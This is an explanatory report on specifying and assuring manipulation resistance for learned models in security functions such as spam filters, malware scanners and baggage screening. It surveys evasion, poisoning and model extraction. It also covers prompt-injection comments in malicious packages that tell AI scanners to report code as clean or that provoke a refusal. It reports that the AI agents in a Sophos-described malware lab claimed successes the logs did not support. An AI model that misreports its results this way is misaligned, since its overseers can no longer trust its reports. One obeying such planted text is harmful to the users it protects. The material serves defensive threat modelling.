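# Security requirements for AI components in security functions: specifying, building and assuring resistance to manipulation

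## What it means for a learned model to perform a security function

A security function is the part of a system that enforces a security rule, such as blocking malware, refusing an impostor or keeping weapons off an aircraft. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary entry *security functions* applies the term to the hardware, software or firmware responsible for enforcing a system's security policy. Engineers used to write most of that software as explicit rules, but in many products a learned model now performs part of the function. A learned model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples. Developers give a learning algorithm many files, messages or images with the right answers, and the algorithm derives a way to tell them apart. The people the rule is meant to stop benefit when the model errs, so some of them look for its mistakes. Adversarial manipulation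 is any deliberate act that makes a learned model give the output an attacker wants. Security requirements for such a model state how much manipulation it must withstand, and assurance is the work of showing that it does.

Five of these functions are familiar from daily life.

| Security function | What the model examines | A missed attack | A false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baggage screening | An X-ray or CT image of a bag | A weapon or bomb passes the checkpoint | Staff open a harmless bag |
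| Malware filtering | A file's contents or behaviour | A malicious program runs | A legitimate program stops working |
| Spam filtering | A message's text, sender and headers | Junk or fraudulent mail reaches the inbox | A wanted message lands in the junk folder |
| Payment-fraud detection | Amount, merchant, device, account history | A thief's payment clears | A customer's card fails at the till |
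| Face verification | A camera picture and a reference photograph | An impostor gets into the account | The rightful owner cannot get in |

### Where the model sits

A model may decide a case, route it to other checks, or rank it for human review. When it decides, its output takes effect without further review, as when a message goes to the junk folder or a phone unlocks.

A routing model chooses which checks each case receives. Gmail, for example, uses a model to identify file types so that each file goes to a suitable scanner. The model does not block files itself, but if it misroutes a malicious file, the scanner that would have recognised the file never receives it, and that scanner's statistics do not record a miss.

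Ranking is common where staff make the final judgement. A bank's analysts, for example, may work down a ranked list of suspicious payments until their shift ends. A thief's payment can escape review even if it looks suspicious, provided it ranks below the point where the analysts run out of time, and a flood of suspicious-looking decoys can push it there. One product may combine these arrangements, such as a face check that accepts clear matches and sends doubtful ones to an employee, so a requirement has to specify which arrangement it covers before anyone can assess the consequences of an error.

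### Thresholds and errors

Most of these models are classifiers, which sort inputs into harmful and benign. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, a paper of 2005, worked with a type simple enough to show the mechanism. They trained two spam filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages that volunteers had labelled as spam or legitimate. One of the two, a naive Bayes filter, scores a message by adding up the evidence from its features, such as the words it contains:

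score = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)]

The first term reflects how common spam is overall. Each of the other terms compares how often a word occurs in spam with how often it occurs in legitimate mail, so "Viagra" raises the score and a word typical of ordinary correspondence lowers it. The filter classifies the message as spam if the score exceeds a threshold. The other filter, a maximum entropy model, also uses weights and a threshold but sets the weights by a different method. Modern neural networks replace the sum with a far more complicated calculation, but they usually still produce a score, and someone still has to choose the threshold.

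Lowering the threshold reduces missed attacks (false negatives) but increases false alarms (false positives). Suppose a malware filter examines a million files, of which 1,000 are malicious, and misclassifies 1% of each class. It misses 10 malicious files and blocks 9,990 harmless ones, about ten false alarms for every attack it stops. Operators facing that many false alarms tend to raise the threshold, which makes evasion easier. Lowd and Meek fixed the false-alarm rate of their filters at 10%; when they briefly tried 5%, the filters became more vulnerable to attack.

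An attacker may want to cause false alarms as well as missed attacks. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of an unscrupulous merchant who wants a security system to block a competitor's customers as intruders. The paper links missed attacks to a failure of integrity, because hostile input gets through, and false alarms to a failure of availability, because they block legitimate use. If false alarms lead a filter's owner to switch it off, hostile input gets through as well, so the filter has failed in both respects.

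### Four kinds of manipulation

The vocabulary for attacks on learned models is mostly settled, and NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) classifies these attacks. Four terms matter most for security functions.

Evasion means altering an input so that a deployed model produces the wrong output. For example, a spammer can evade a filter by padding a sales pitch with words typical of legitimate mail.

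Poisoning means corrupting the training data or feedback so that the model learns an error useful to the attacker. In an example from Barreno and colleagues, a spammer sends harmless messages that use the same words as a planned advertisement in a different order. If the filter ignores word order and the defender retrains it on those messages, the advertisement later looks benign to the filter.

In model extraction, an attacker copies a model's behaviour by querying it, often to prepare evasion offline. Someone with a subscription to a malware scanner could submit thousands of files, record the verdicts and train a substitute on them. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005), an early study of what queries reveal about a filter, showed that an attacker who only wants to get an input past the filter with few changes can need much less knowledge than a full reconstruction would require.

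Prompt injection is a newer attack that concerns language models. The attacker places text in the material being examined so that the model treats it as an instruction. The textbook chapter *Security and Privacy* describes a content-moderation system that reads the text inside uploaded images, where hidden instructions in a picture might cause it to delete user accounts. The OECD's summary of the NIST taxonomy lists evasion and poisoning under predictive AI and prompt injection under generative AI, so a security function built on a language model is exposed to a type of attack that older classifiers did not face.

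### Why accuracy is not security

The malware filter described earlier misses ten malicious files in a thousand. If an attacker finds one of the ten and sends it to a thousand targets that use the filter, all thousand copies get through, because the same model normally gives the same answer to the same input. The filter's miss rate on the files this attacker sends is 100%, even though its miss rate on ordinary malicious files is still 1%.

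The 1% is an average over a sample, and it predicts future performance only if future files resemble that sample, an assumption statisticians call stationarity. An attacker can break this assumption by choosing what to send, and Barreno and colleagues put the broken assumption at the centre of the problem of secure learning. Letting the model adapt as its data drift is not enough. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) points out that methods for drifting data allow for change over time but not for change that depends on the classifier itself, which is the kind an adversary makes.

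Finding one missed file may not be hard when anyone can obtain the product. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, observed that an adversary with access to a publicly available intrusion detector can check beforehand, unseen by the defender, that an intrusion will pass every deployment of the same classifier. The damage then depends on how quickly the defender responds, which an accuracy figure does not measure. The file gets through every time until someone notices it and blocks it or retrains the model. In Lowd and Meek's preliminary results, frequent retraining worked well against their attacks, especially with extra weight on the newest examples.

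The same experiments show that a gain in accuracy can come with a new weakness. At the same false-alarm rate, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes, but it relied much more heavily on single features. Lowd and Meek rescaled the weights so that added words totaling −1 would get half of the currently blocked spam past the filter. The most helpful single feature for a spammer weighed −0.63 in the maximum entropy filter and −0.13 in naive Bayes. An attacker who could identify the strongest features would therefore gain more from each one against the more accurate filter.

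Lowd and Meek first simulated a spammer who gets no feedback and has to guess which added words will help a message pass the filter. Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam. Words common in ordinary English but rare in spam worked far better. With the best word list for each filter, about 112 added words got half the blocked spam past naive Bayes, while maximum entropy, the more accurate filter, held up slightly better at about 149. Once the spammer could send test messages and see the verdicts, 30 words were enough to get half the blocked spam past either filter. The security ranking of two filters can therefore depend on what the attacker knows, which is part of the threat model, and can't be determined from accuracy on ordinary mail alone.

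### The luggage scanner and the early research

*The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a handbook chapter by Bostrom and Yudkowsky that circulated as a draft in 2011 and was published in 2014, contains a much-quoted statement of the problem from outside computer security. It lists robustness against manipulation, alongside transparency and predictability, among the properties that society should want from algorithms that take over human judgements. Its example is a hypothetical machine vision system that scans airline luggage for bombs. The system has to withstand people who deliberately search for flaws in the algorithm, such as "a shape that, placed next to a pistol in one's luggage, would neutralize recognition" of the weapon. This flaw is a good example because the pistol is not hidden, and a person looking at the same image might see it at once.

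They add that robustness against manipulation is an ordinary criterion in information security, "nearly the criterion". The "nearly" is needed because security engineers conventionally want confidentiality as well as integrity and availability, and a scanner that no one can fool may still leak its stored images. But the phrase is about right for the narrower question of whether a security function does its job, since a filter that works only on people who are not trying to beat it has little value as a barrier.

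Bostrom and Yudkowsky add that the criterion does not appear often in machine-learning journals, which they say focus more on topics such as how an algorithm scales on larger parallel systems. Published work partly supports this. Dalvi and colleagues wrote in 2004 that the presence of an adversary had received "little attention from the research community", although spam filtering, fraud detection, intrusion detection and several other applications all involved one. They modelled the problem as a game between a classifier and an adversary, taking into account the costs and gains of each, and built a spam filter that anticipates the spammer's best reply. In their experiments, which assumed that each side knows the other's parameters, it could greatly outperform a standard filter.

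The following year, Lowd and Meek called that assumption unrealistic and replaced it with an attacker who learns by sending queries. In 2006, Barreno and colleagues asked whether machine learning can be secure and classified the possible attacks. They left the question open and listed research problems, including how to measure an attack's effects and how to escape the arms race of retraining.

All three groups published at conferences, where much computer science appears first, so someone who read only journals would have missed their work. The journal *Machine Learning* did publish a paper on the subject by Barreno and colleagues in 2010, before the 2011 draft. A few papers cannot refute a claim about what appears "often", and the complaint seems fair as a description of the field's priorities. Still, by 2011 researchers working on the problem had produced a taxonomy, a cost model and experiments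 on real mail.

### Software assurance and the meaning of "immunity"

Software assurance, the practice of producing grounds for trusting the software in a security function, long predates learned models. NIST's glossary entry for *software assurance* gives two types of definition. One defines assurance as the level of confidence that software functions as intended and is free of vulnerabilities, whether deliberate or accidental. The other defines it as the planned, systematic activities that make products conform to requirements and standards. Woody and Ellison (2017), in *Software Assurance Measurement*, divide the task into showing that the requirements define the right security behaviour and showing that the finished product satisfies them. They also note that software is never free of defects, and cite a US average of 0.75 defects per function point, a unit of the functionality that software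 delivers. Assurance therefore means justified confidence, not proof that the software is perfect. With a learned model, the difficulty starts at the requirements, because nobody can fully specify which images show a weapon or which messages are spam, so developers supply examples instead.

A requirement for a model "immune to manipulation" therefore cannot be kept as written. Taken literally, it means that no input will ever fool the model, but the model only approximates a boundary that nobody has specified. *Security and Privacy* concludes that no defence can entirely prevent exploitable errors, and that many security properties cannot be achieved at the level of the model alone. For poisoning, Kearns and Li proved in 1993 (cited by Barreno and colleagues) that a learner can in general achieve a target error rate of ε only if the attacker controls less than ε/(1+ε) of the training data.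 If the target is 1%, an attacker who controls 1% of the training data already exceeds this limit.

Conventional security evaluators stopped expecting immunity some time ago. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying security products, they certify resistance up to a named "attack potential". *Scheme Note 22 Vulnerability Assessment*, from FMV, the Swedish defence agency that hosts a certification body, lists the grades as Basic, Enhanced-Basic, Moderate, High and Beyond High. A product evaluated at AVA_VAN.2 has shown resistance to Basic attackers, but its evaluators must still report the known weaknesses that an Enhanced-Basic attacker could exploit. For smartcards, *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, rates an attack by the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access to it and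 equipment it requires.

The early research on learned filters arrived at the same idea from economics. In the model of Dalvi and colleagues, an adversary changes a malicious input *x* into a disguised version *x′* only when

W(*x*, *x′*) < ΔU

where W is the cost of the change and ΔU is what the adversary gains from getting through. The cost includes damage to the attacker's own purpose: a spammer will not disguise an advertisement so thoroughly that it stops selling anything. Lowd and Meek turned this into a property of the classifier, its minimal adversarial cost, which is the cost of the cheapest input that the classifier accepts as benign. A defence that raises this figure has achieved something even if it leaves errors in place.

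For a very simple detector, one can calculate how much data an attacker needs to poison it. Barreno and colleagues analysed a detector that draws a sphere of fixed size around the average of its training data, treats everything inside as normal, and retrains on whatever it has accepted. An attacker can move the sphere towards a chosen target by feeding the detector points near the edge. If the detector starts with N honest examples and the attacker needs to move the sphere by D times its radius, the attack takes at least N(e^D − 1) points. With 1,000 honest examples, that is about 1,700 points for a shift of one radius and 6,400 for two. The researchers chose this detector because it is easy to analyse mathematically, and a deployed neural network has no such formula. But the same form of result, a minimum effort for a specified attacker, carries over. Here the attacker knows the algorithm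 and supplies all the new data.

A usable requirement specifies the attacker's access and the amount of effort the component must withstand. Instead of "the malware filter shall be immune to evasion", it might read "an attacker who can submit files and see verdicts, but has no access to the model's parameters, shall not obtain, within 10,000 submissions and 30 days, a working malicious file that passes the filter". The numbers are illustrative. Whoever sets them has to account for reuse, because an attacker who finds one file that passes can send out copies of it until the defender reacts. A search that costs more than one successful attack is worth may still be profitable if the attacker can use the file a thousand times.

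## How attackers have manipulated models in security products

Anyone who sets numbers like these needs to know what attackers have tried. The public record contains a handful of well-described attempts by criminals, at least one by a state-aligned group, and several demonstrations by researchers. Investigators can usually show that an attempt took place, but seldom whether it worked.

### Spammers and Gmail's "not spam" reports

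Gmail users can report that a message in the junk folder is not spam, and a filter that learns from these reports can also learn from false ones. Bursztein (2018) writes in *Attacks against machine learning* that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge amounts of spam as legitimate mail. Google saw at least four large attempts at this kind of poisoning between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. The attempts are well established, because Google could see the reports arrive, but Bursztein does not state whether any of them changed the filter.

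In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that an attacker could make a spam filter called SpamBayes useless by poisoning only 1% of its training messages. They also showed that an attacker could stop a victim from receiving particular emails. The 1% figure is hard to apply to Gmail, because 1% of Gmail's training data would be an enormous number of messages and Google can limit how much any one account contributes.

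Another spammer exploited a difference between what the filter read and what the recipient saw. If an email contained the same attachment several times, Gmail displayed only the last copy, so the spammer added an invisible first part filled with the names of reputable websites. Unlike Lowd and Meek's simulated spammer, who padded the visible text, this one could add any number of innocent words without the reader noticing. Bursztein describes the case as an attempt and does not give its success rate either.

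### A laboratory for testing malware

Criminals can also find out in advance whether a file will get past a product. Bursztein describes underground services that test a customer's file against all antivirus software, and others that disguise a malicious document until nothing detects it and offer a warranty.

Sophos' *Pointing a Cursor at evading detection* describes a private laboratory that did similar work. Its operator set up several virtual machines (simulated computers). One ran Sophos' endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which watches a computer for signs of an attack. Another ran CrowdStrike's equivalent, and a third had no EDR software, for comparison. The operator also developed malware to get past Microsoft's Windows Defender. AI agents helped to write, test and revise the tools. One agent, based on the language model Claude Opus 4.5, set rules for the others.

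Sophos linked the work to known ransomware deployment and data theft. Rafe Pilling, the company's director of threat intelligence, declined to name the group because investigations are continuing, but said it is active and affects organisations globally (Help Net Security, *Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion*).

The laboratory produced nearly 80 modules, which tested more than 70 evasion techniques. The AI agents first reported that most of them failed and then, after several rounds of changes, that almost all succeeded. Sophos found that the logged test output did not necessarily support this. Pilling thinks hallucination, language models' tendency to produce false statements, probably explains part of the mismatch. Sophos's own product had also detected some of the files. The investigation began when an unfamiliar machine appeared in a customer's account and triggered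 alerts for malicious files in a test folder.

The report therefore shows that someone with ties to ransomware tried payloads against three named products, but it does not give the success rate. It also does not show that any payload evaded a learned model. EDR products generally combine learned models with fixed rules and behaviour monitoring, so a payload that gets through may have evaded any of these or used a route that none of them covered.

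### Packages with messages for AI scanners

Programmers build much of their software from packages of ready-made code, which they download from public registries such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. Criminals publish malicious packages there, and security companies scan new uploads to catch them. Some scanners now pass the code to a language model, so a package's author can include text meant for the model that has no effect when the program runs.

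The security company Koi found such text in an npm package called eslint-plugin-unicorn-ts-2, which imitated a popular code-checking tool and stole credentials from the computers that installed it. In a line that the program never used, the attacker told the reader to forget everything it knew and claimed that the code was legitimate. Koi does not know whether this fooled any security tool. The package had nearly 17,000 downloads, but a simpler explanation for its survival is that npm left it online after a scanning project identified an earlier version as malicious in February 2024, and that the vulnerability databases never flagged the version with the message.

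A larger case followed in June 2026, when attackers published infected versions of legitimate Python packages, many of them for bioinformatics, in attacks known as Hades. The malware stole passwords and access keys. The first wave infected 37 package files across 19 packages, according to Zscaler's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution*. SC Media reported that the wider family of attacks had affected 473 package files on npm and PyPI since 1 June.

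The Hades malware began with a long comment, which computers skip but a language model reads. Accounts of the comment differ. Zscaler relays a StepSecurity analysis that describes it as an instruction to the model to ignore the code below and report the package as clean. Raj (2026), in *Shai-Hulud "Hades" Wave Hits Six PyPI Bioinformatics Packages via Stolen Tokens*, examined a sample in which the comment was a request for instructions for making biological and nuclear weapons. OSV's *Malicious code in pyphetools (PyPI)* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes such text as intended to trigger a safety refusal.

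Both approaches can get a malicious package through. If the model follows an instruction to call the package clean, the scanner records a wrong verdict. If the model refuses to continue, there is no verdict, and the package passes only if the surrounding software treats a missing verdict as a pass. An evaluator who measured only the model's accuracy on completed scans would miss this second failure.

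None of these accounts names a scanner that the comment defeated. Raj's employer, Endor Labs, had six of the packages quarantined within 30 minutes of publication. One warning sign, which did not depend on the text of the code, was that the attackers had uploaded the packages with a JavaScript tool that Python projects do not normally use. Stolen data still began to arrive in the attackers' account within about 20 minutes, so the quick response did not prevent all the damage.

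Socket, the company that first reported the Hades wave, said that conventional detection rules still work and that the comment is a "practical anti-analysis trick against naive LLM-first triage systems" (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*). These systems rely on a language model for the first look at a file, without clearly marking the file's contents as untrusted.

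It is less clear who was responsible. OSV attributes the campaign to a criminal group called TeamPCP. Zscaler is highly confident in that attribution for earlier waves, but less so for anything after 12 May 2026, when the group published its malware's source code and anyone could reuse it.

### GuardBreaker

In September 2026 the security company ESET reported the same kind of trick in an attack by UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, on a target in Ukraine. The group used a script with a comment asking for help to build a nuclear weapon. ESET named the technique GuardBreaker and interpreted it as an attempt to make an AI code scanner refuse the request and stop before it reached the malicious part of the file.

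The attribution rests partly on the script having downloaded and installed MATCHBOIL, a program that downloads further malware and that, according to ESET, only UAC-0099 uses. Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware to trip AI safety guardrails* reports that UAC-0099 typically targets the transport and energy sectors. Researchers have seen the group break into networks and hand suitable victims over to Sandworm, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence. Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, had documented the chain of infection in July.

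ESET does not report that the comment stopped a scanner, or that the target used a scanner with a language model. ESET infers from the comment that the attackers expected AI somewhere in the defences. This is plausible, because the group had also checked for conventional malware-analysis tools in other recent attacks. But a one-sentence comment takes almost no effort to add, so the group may have included it on the off chance that it would help.

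ESET classifies GuardBreaker as a very simple form of prompt injection. If it works, it is because the model treats a sentence in the material it is examining as a request to answer, and refuses. The comment does not instruct the model to approve the file. The attacker needs no access to the model and only has to know that many models refuse such requests, which is widely known.

### Researchers and the copied Proofpoint model

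Researchers at the company Silent Break Security carried out the best-known attack on a commercial email filter's model in 2019. Proofpoint's email protection product wrote its scores into message headers, the technical lines that accompany an email. The researchers collected these scores, trained a copy of the model on them and studied the copy to learn what produced a good score. Copying a model in this way is called model extraction. Here it was preparation for a transfer attack, in which an evasion developed on a substitute model is used against the real one.

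NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), the official US record of the vulnerability, confirms that an attacker could build such a copy and use it to write emails that score better. It describes delivering malicious emails as the attacker's goal but does not state that any arrived. AVID (2023), an entry in a database of AI vulnerabilities, says that the researchers did get malicious emails past the live system undetected.

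Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) identifies the copied component as MLX, a spam detection engine that customers commonly use with a second scoring service. Where both are running, a better score from MLX does not necessarily get an email delivered. It is well established that the researchers could copy the model, but the effect on a particular customer would have depended on the rest of the installation. PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion* classifies the case as an exercise. It reproduces an entry from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

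Proofpoint's product supplied a numerical score with each message, so the researchers did not have to break into it to get the information. A score is more informative than a plain verdict, and verdicts alone had already helped Lowd and Meek's simulated spammer.

### Cheap tricks and optimised attacks

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese et al., 2023) argues that attackers prefer low-effort tricks to optimised attacks. Much academic work on evasion assumes instead that the attacker computes gradients. A gradient shows how each small change to an input would move the model's score, so an attacker who has it can pick the most effective changes without guessing.

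The criminal and state-aligned cases fit that argument well. Spammers need many accounts to send Gmail false reports, and Bursztein says black-market forums routinely sell them. The attackers behind GuardBreaker and the malicious packages needed only to write some text. ESET mentions another npm package that repeated the phrase "You're absolutely right!" tens of thousands of times, apparently so that a model would hit its input limit before reaching the malicious code. Of the attacks on commercial products described here, only the researchers' attack on Proofpoint involved building a substitute model.

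But attackers may prefer simple tricks because the defences are weak. An attacker who weighs effort against gains, as in the model of Dalvi and colleagues, will choose the disguise that works with the least effort. If scanners start to treat a refusal as a warning sign, a comment about nuclear weapons becomes useless or even gives the file away. A group that still wants to get in then has a reason to put in more effort. We can't infer from attacks on the products of the time what the same attackers would do against better ones.

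A common reply to Apruzzese and colleagues is that AI tools are making the harder methods practical. The Sophos laboratory provides some evidence for this. Its AI agents had instructions to read published security research, extract evasion techniques, prepare a test environment, run the techniques and report the findings. This work would otherwise take a skilled person considerable time. Sophos concludes that this use of AI lowers the barrier to sophisticated attacks.

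Sophos also reports that humans directed the workflow, that AI mainly coordinated the work and supported experiments, and that the agents' claims of success were unreliable. The operator tried known techniques in large numbers against the real products, and Sophos does not mention anyone computing gradients or training a substitute model. The case is therefore better evidence that AI makes trial and error easier than that it lets ordinary criminals carry out optimised attacks. Easier trial and error is still a serious problem, because an attacker needs only one version to get past the product.

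On present evidence, Apruzzese and colleagues are right about what attackers mostly do. A defender who tested only against gradient-based attacks would have missed the method used in every attack on an AI scanner described above. It would still be rash to assume that optimised attacks never happen, partly because of how cases become known.

### Why the record is biased

When a malicious file gets past a filter, the filter records it as harmless, and usually nobody looks at it again. An evasion therefore becomes public mainly when something else detects it. In one PromptRiskDB example, phishing websites evaded a model that detects visual imitations of well-known brands. The case is on record because other components of the same system identified the sites.

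This bias affects some methods more than others. A comment about nuclear weapons is easy to recognise once somebody opens the file, and Koi trained its detection engine to look for text of this kind. An input that an attacker has optimised against a substitute model may contain nothing an analyst would recognise as an attack on a model. Published cases would therefore probably include more simple tricks than optimised attacks even if criminals used both equally often. The bias is not evidence that criminals use optimised attacks, but it makes the absence of published cases weaker evidence that they don't.

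Fraud against face checks differs in that victims may notice it themselves. In a camera injection attack, a fraudster replaces the camera's picture with false video. If the fraudster then empties an account, its owner will complain, and the bank will learn that an impostor got in. The bank still won't know how, because the fraudster could also have stolen a password or tricked an employee. Even when investigators confirm a camera injection, the face-matching model may have correctly matched the video to the customer's face. In that case, the system failed because it accepted the video as a live camera picture. Totals for identity fraud or "deepfake" fraud therefore cannot be used as the model's error rate unless investigators have established which part of the check failed.

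Most of the published accounts come from companies that sell protection. These companies have data that outsiders lack, but they also benefit from alarming reports. Koi ends its account by inviting readers to book a demonstration of the engine that found the package, and ESET recommends a multi-layered approach and managed detection services. A company has less reason to publish its own product's failures, which may be why the accounts so often leave out outcomes. Admissions that make a story less dramatic, such as Koi's statement that it does not know whether the trick worked and Sophos's doubts about the laboratory's success rate, deserve more weight.

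Repeated coverage can also make one campaign look like a trend. Schneier and SC Media both rely on Socket for their descriptions of the comment in Hades, and Zscaler relies on StepSecurity.

Collections of threats have a similar weakness. In *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025) gathered 93 threats to machine-learning systems in general, 55 of them from peer-reviewed papers, 26 from MITRE ATLAS and 12 from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. Only 38 of the 93 (about 41%) came from incident collections, and even fewer may have been real attacks. Foundjem and colleagues describe the ATLAS cases as real-world incidents, but ATLAS also includes exercises such as the one against Proofpoint.

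## How to specify the threat model

Such a count does not show which attackers a particular product will face. Whoever writes the requirements has to make that judgement and record it in a threat model, a written statement of what the attackers want, what they know, what they can reach and what resources they have. Designers, testers and buyers can then work from the same assumptions. It helps to write the threat model in a fixed order, because each answer limits the sensible answers to the next question.

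### The rule and the path that enforces it

The first step is to state the security rule that the attacker wants to break, without mentioning the model. At an airport, the rule might be that no passenger takes a gun or a knife to the gate. "The detector shall recognise knives" is a poor substitute, because a passenger can still get a knife through if the detector recognises it but nobody acts on the alarm. *Odyssey*, a report from the US research organisation MITRE (Winder, Jubinski and colleagues, 2021), separates consequences for the model from consequences for the system around it. An attacker who hides something from the model makes its output wrong. The system is harmed when this lets the attacker get past a protection, run unauthorised code or assume someone else's identity.

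The threat model should next trace one bag, file or face from arrival to the final decision and list every model, fixed rule and person involved. An emailed script might pass through a model that identifies its file type, then a scanner for that type, then a language model that analyses the code. If any one of them can block the script, the attacker has to get past them all, unless the first model misidentifies the file type and the script skips the later checks as a result. The list should also state what happens when a model returns no verdict.

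An attack can also come through whatever produced the model. *Threats, Vulnerabilities, and Controls of Machine Learning Based Systems* (Kawamoto, Miyake and colleagues, 2023) treats everyone who supplies part of a system as a possible attacker. Different companies may supply the training data, a pre-trained model and the learning software, and each supplier's staff can tamper with something different.

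An attacker may not need a model error at all. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) raises this point about research on subtle markings that make a self-driving car misread a stop sign. Someone who wants to cause a crash can knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. Similarly, a smuggler with a friend on the airport staff could get around the detector instead of fooling it. The threat model should mention such routes and name the control that deals with them, because a robust detector does not by itself make a checkpoint secure.

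### The attacker's goal

The goal follows from the rule and must be specific enough to determine whether an attack has succeeded. An experiment on baggage X-rays shows what can go wrong. In *X-Adv*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) added specially shaped objects to X-ray images of bags containing knives and scissors, then measured the mean average precision of several detectors. This measure combines how many items a detector finds with how many of its detections are correct. A perfect detector scores 100%.

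In the main experiments, any wrong label counted as a success for the attacker, and the overall score of one detector, DOAM, fell from 74% to 23%. But a detector that labels a folding knife as scissors still marks a prohibited item, and an officer will still open the bag. Another experiment used the goal a smuggler would have, which is that the detector detects nothing there. The score then fell only to 39%, but the detector missed more items, 1,632 against 1,274. An evaluator who relied on the overall score would have picked the less dangerous attack as the worst case.

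False alarms need their own entry in the threat model if an attacker could benefit from causing them. A group that wants to slow down a checkpoint, or make officers lose patience with the detector, can use bags that contain nothing illegal, so it risks much less with each attempt than a smuggler does.

### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker has the model's parameters. NIST's broader definition also includes knowledge of the training data, the architecture and any defences, so it covers adaptive attacks, which are designed to defeat a known defence. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe results. NIST uses "grey-box" for attackers between the two, such as one who knows the model's architecture but not its parameters.

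Black-box attackers have two main methods. In a query attack, the attacker submits an input, observes the result, changes the input and tries again. Recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to evade a classifier, according to NIST, though evading a product with several layers of checks may take more. In a transfer attack, such as the researchers' attack on Proofpoint, the attacker develops the input on a substitute model and then uses it on the real system. A limit on queries can stop a query attack but may do nothing against a transfer attack, because the attacker can build the substitute from public data without contacting the real system before the attack.

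Labels such as "black-box" are too coarse to use alone. A "black-box" attacker may know nothing about a product or may have read its developers' papers. MITRE ATLAS, the catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists searching for such papers as a technique. According to the copy of ATLAS distributed by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, knowing the architecture helps an attacker build a more realistic substitute model. A threat model should therefore state separately whether the attacker knows the architecture, the parameters, the training data, the threshold and the defences.

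NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical, since they need only the interface that ordinary users have, and describes white-box analysis mainly as a test against the worst case. But white-box attackers are realistic for some products, because an ordinary customer has the access that the worst case assumes.

### What the attacker can reach

An attacker's access is separate from their knowledge. NIST lists six capabilities: control over the training data, its labels, the model, its source code and the inputs it receives in use, and the ability to send queries. The list helps to determine which attacks are possible. For example, a backdoor is a hidden error that the attacker plants during training and later triggers with a particular pattern. Using a backdoor planted through poisoned data requires control over both the training data and later inputs, so a passenger who can only hand over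 a bag would need help from an insider.

The threat model should have a separate entry for the sensor. An attacker who holds a mask up to a camera changes what the sensor sees (a presentation attack), while one who feeds in false video bypasses the sensor. These attacks require different equipment, and a defence against one may do nothing against the other.

An attacker's query access depends heavily on how the vendor delivers the product. If the model runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor receives every query and can limit their number, charge for them or notice that one account has sent 500 versions of the same file. The attacker can open more accounts, but the vendor can still examine the queries. If the product runs on the customer's own computer, an attacker who buys a copy has practically unlimited queries, because each one takes only a little computing time, and the vendor may never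 know about them.

An attacker's tests against a product are not always private, because some products report back to their makers, which is how Sophos found a malware laboratory. An attacker can cut the connection, though this may also disable checks that run on the vendor's servers. The threat model should state whether the product works offline and whether its offline verdicts match its normal ones. It should also record that the buyer has the model file. Encryption delays someone who wants to read the file, but the computer has to decrypt the model to run it, so a requirement should not assume that the parameters will stay secret for the life of the product.

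An attacker can use queries for more than finding an evasion. According to ATLAS, again in CIRCL's copy, legitimate access to a model can let an attacker learn what kind of model it is, check that an attack works before using it, and feed data into the target.

Once a model is published, anyone can download its parameters and the developer cannot take them back, so the assumed attacker has white-box access from that day. This applies to the file-type model that Google uses in Gmail and has published. An operator can still keep the threshold and the surrounding checks secret, or retrain the model and keep the new version private. If the operator retrains it, the published version is still a good substitute for developing transfer attacks, since the two versions probably make many of the same mistakes.

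### What the attacker has to preserve

An object altered to fool the model must also still serve the attacker's purpose. Malware must still run, and a bag must still hold the weapon. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, divide the restrictions on altering real objects into four kinds. They developed the scheme mainly for software, but it also works for luggage.

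The first restriction is on the changes available to the attacker, who may be able to add code to a program but not safely remove any. Second, the modified object must keep its function. No general procedure can decide whether two programs do the same thing, so Pierazzi and colleagues define equivalence by tests that both versions must pass. Third, the object must look plausible, which matters if a person may inspect it. Fourth, the changes must survive any processing the system applies before the input reaches the model. For example, earlier researchers disguised Android malware by adding entries to the file in which an app declares its permissions, but Pierazzi and colleagues point out that a defender can detect and discard permissions the app never uses.

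Such restrictions make attacks harder but not rare. In experiments with 170,000 Android apps, Pierazzi and colleagues automatically produced thousands of altered malicious apps that evaded both DREBIN, a well-known malware classifier, and a version of it hardened against evasion. Each altered app took a few minutes to produce on average. Winder and colleagues cite a commercial case in which researchers got malware past Cylance's detector by adding text that didn't change the program's behaviour.

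Much academic research uses a different restriction. The researcher takes an image *x* that the model classifies correctly as *y* and looks for a change δ such that

f(*x* + δ) ≠ *y*, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where f is the model, ‖δ‖ measures the size of the change across all the pixels, and ε is a limit, usually one so small that people would hardly notice the change. Gilmer and colleagues found these rules, or close variants, in well over fifty papers on defences. They then looked for a real product whose attacker would need to make changes that nobody could notice, and did not find a convincing one. Instead they sorted attackers by what they are free to submit.

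| What the attacker can submit | Example |
|---|---|
| Only a version that nobody could tell from a given original | No convincing case found |
| Any version that keeps the content of a given original | A pirated stream of a boxing match, which may be visibly cropped |
| Anything that looks genuine to a person | A banned visitor in disguise, passing both a camera and a guard |
| Anything that carries the required content | Spam that still advertises, malware that still runs |
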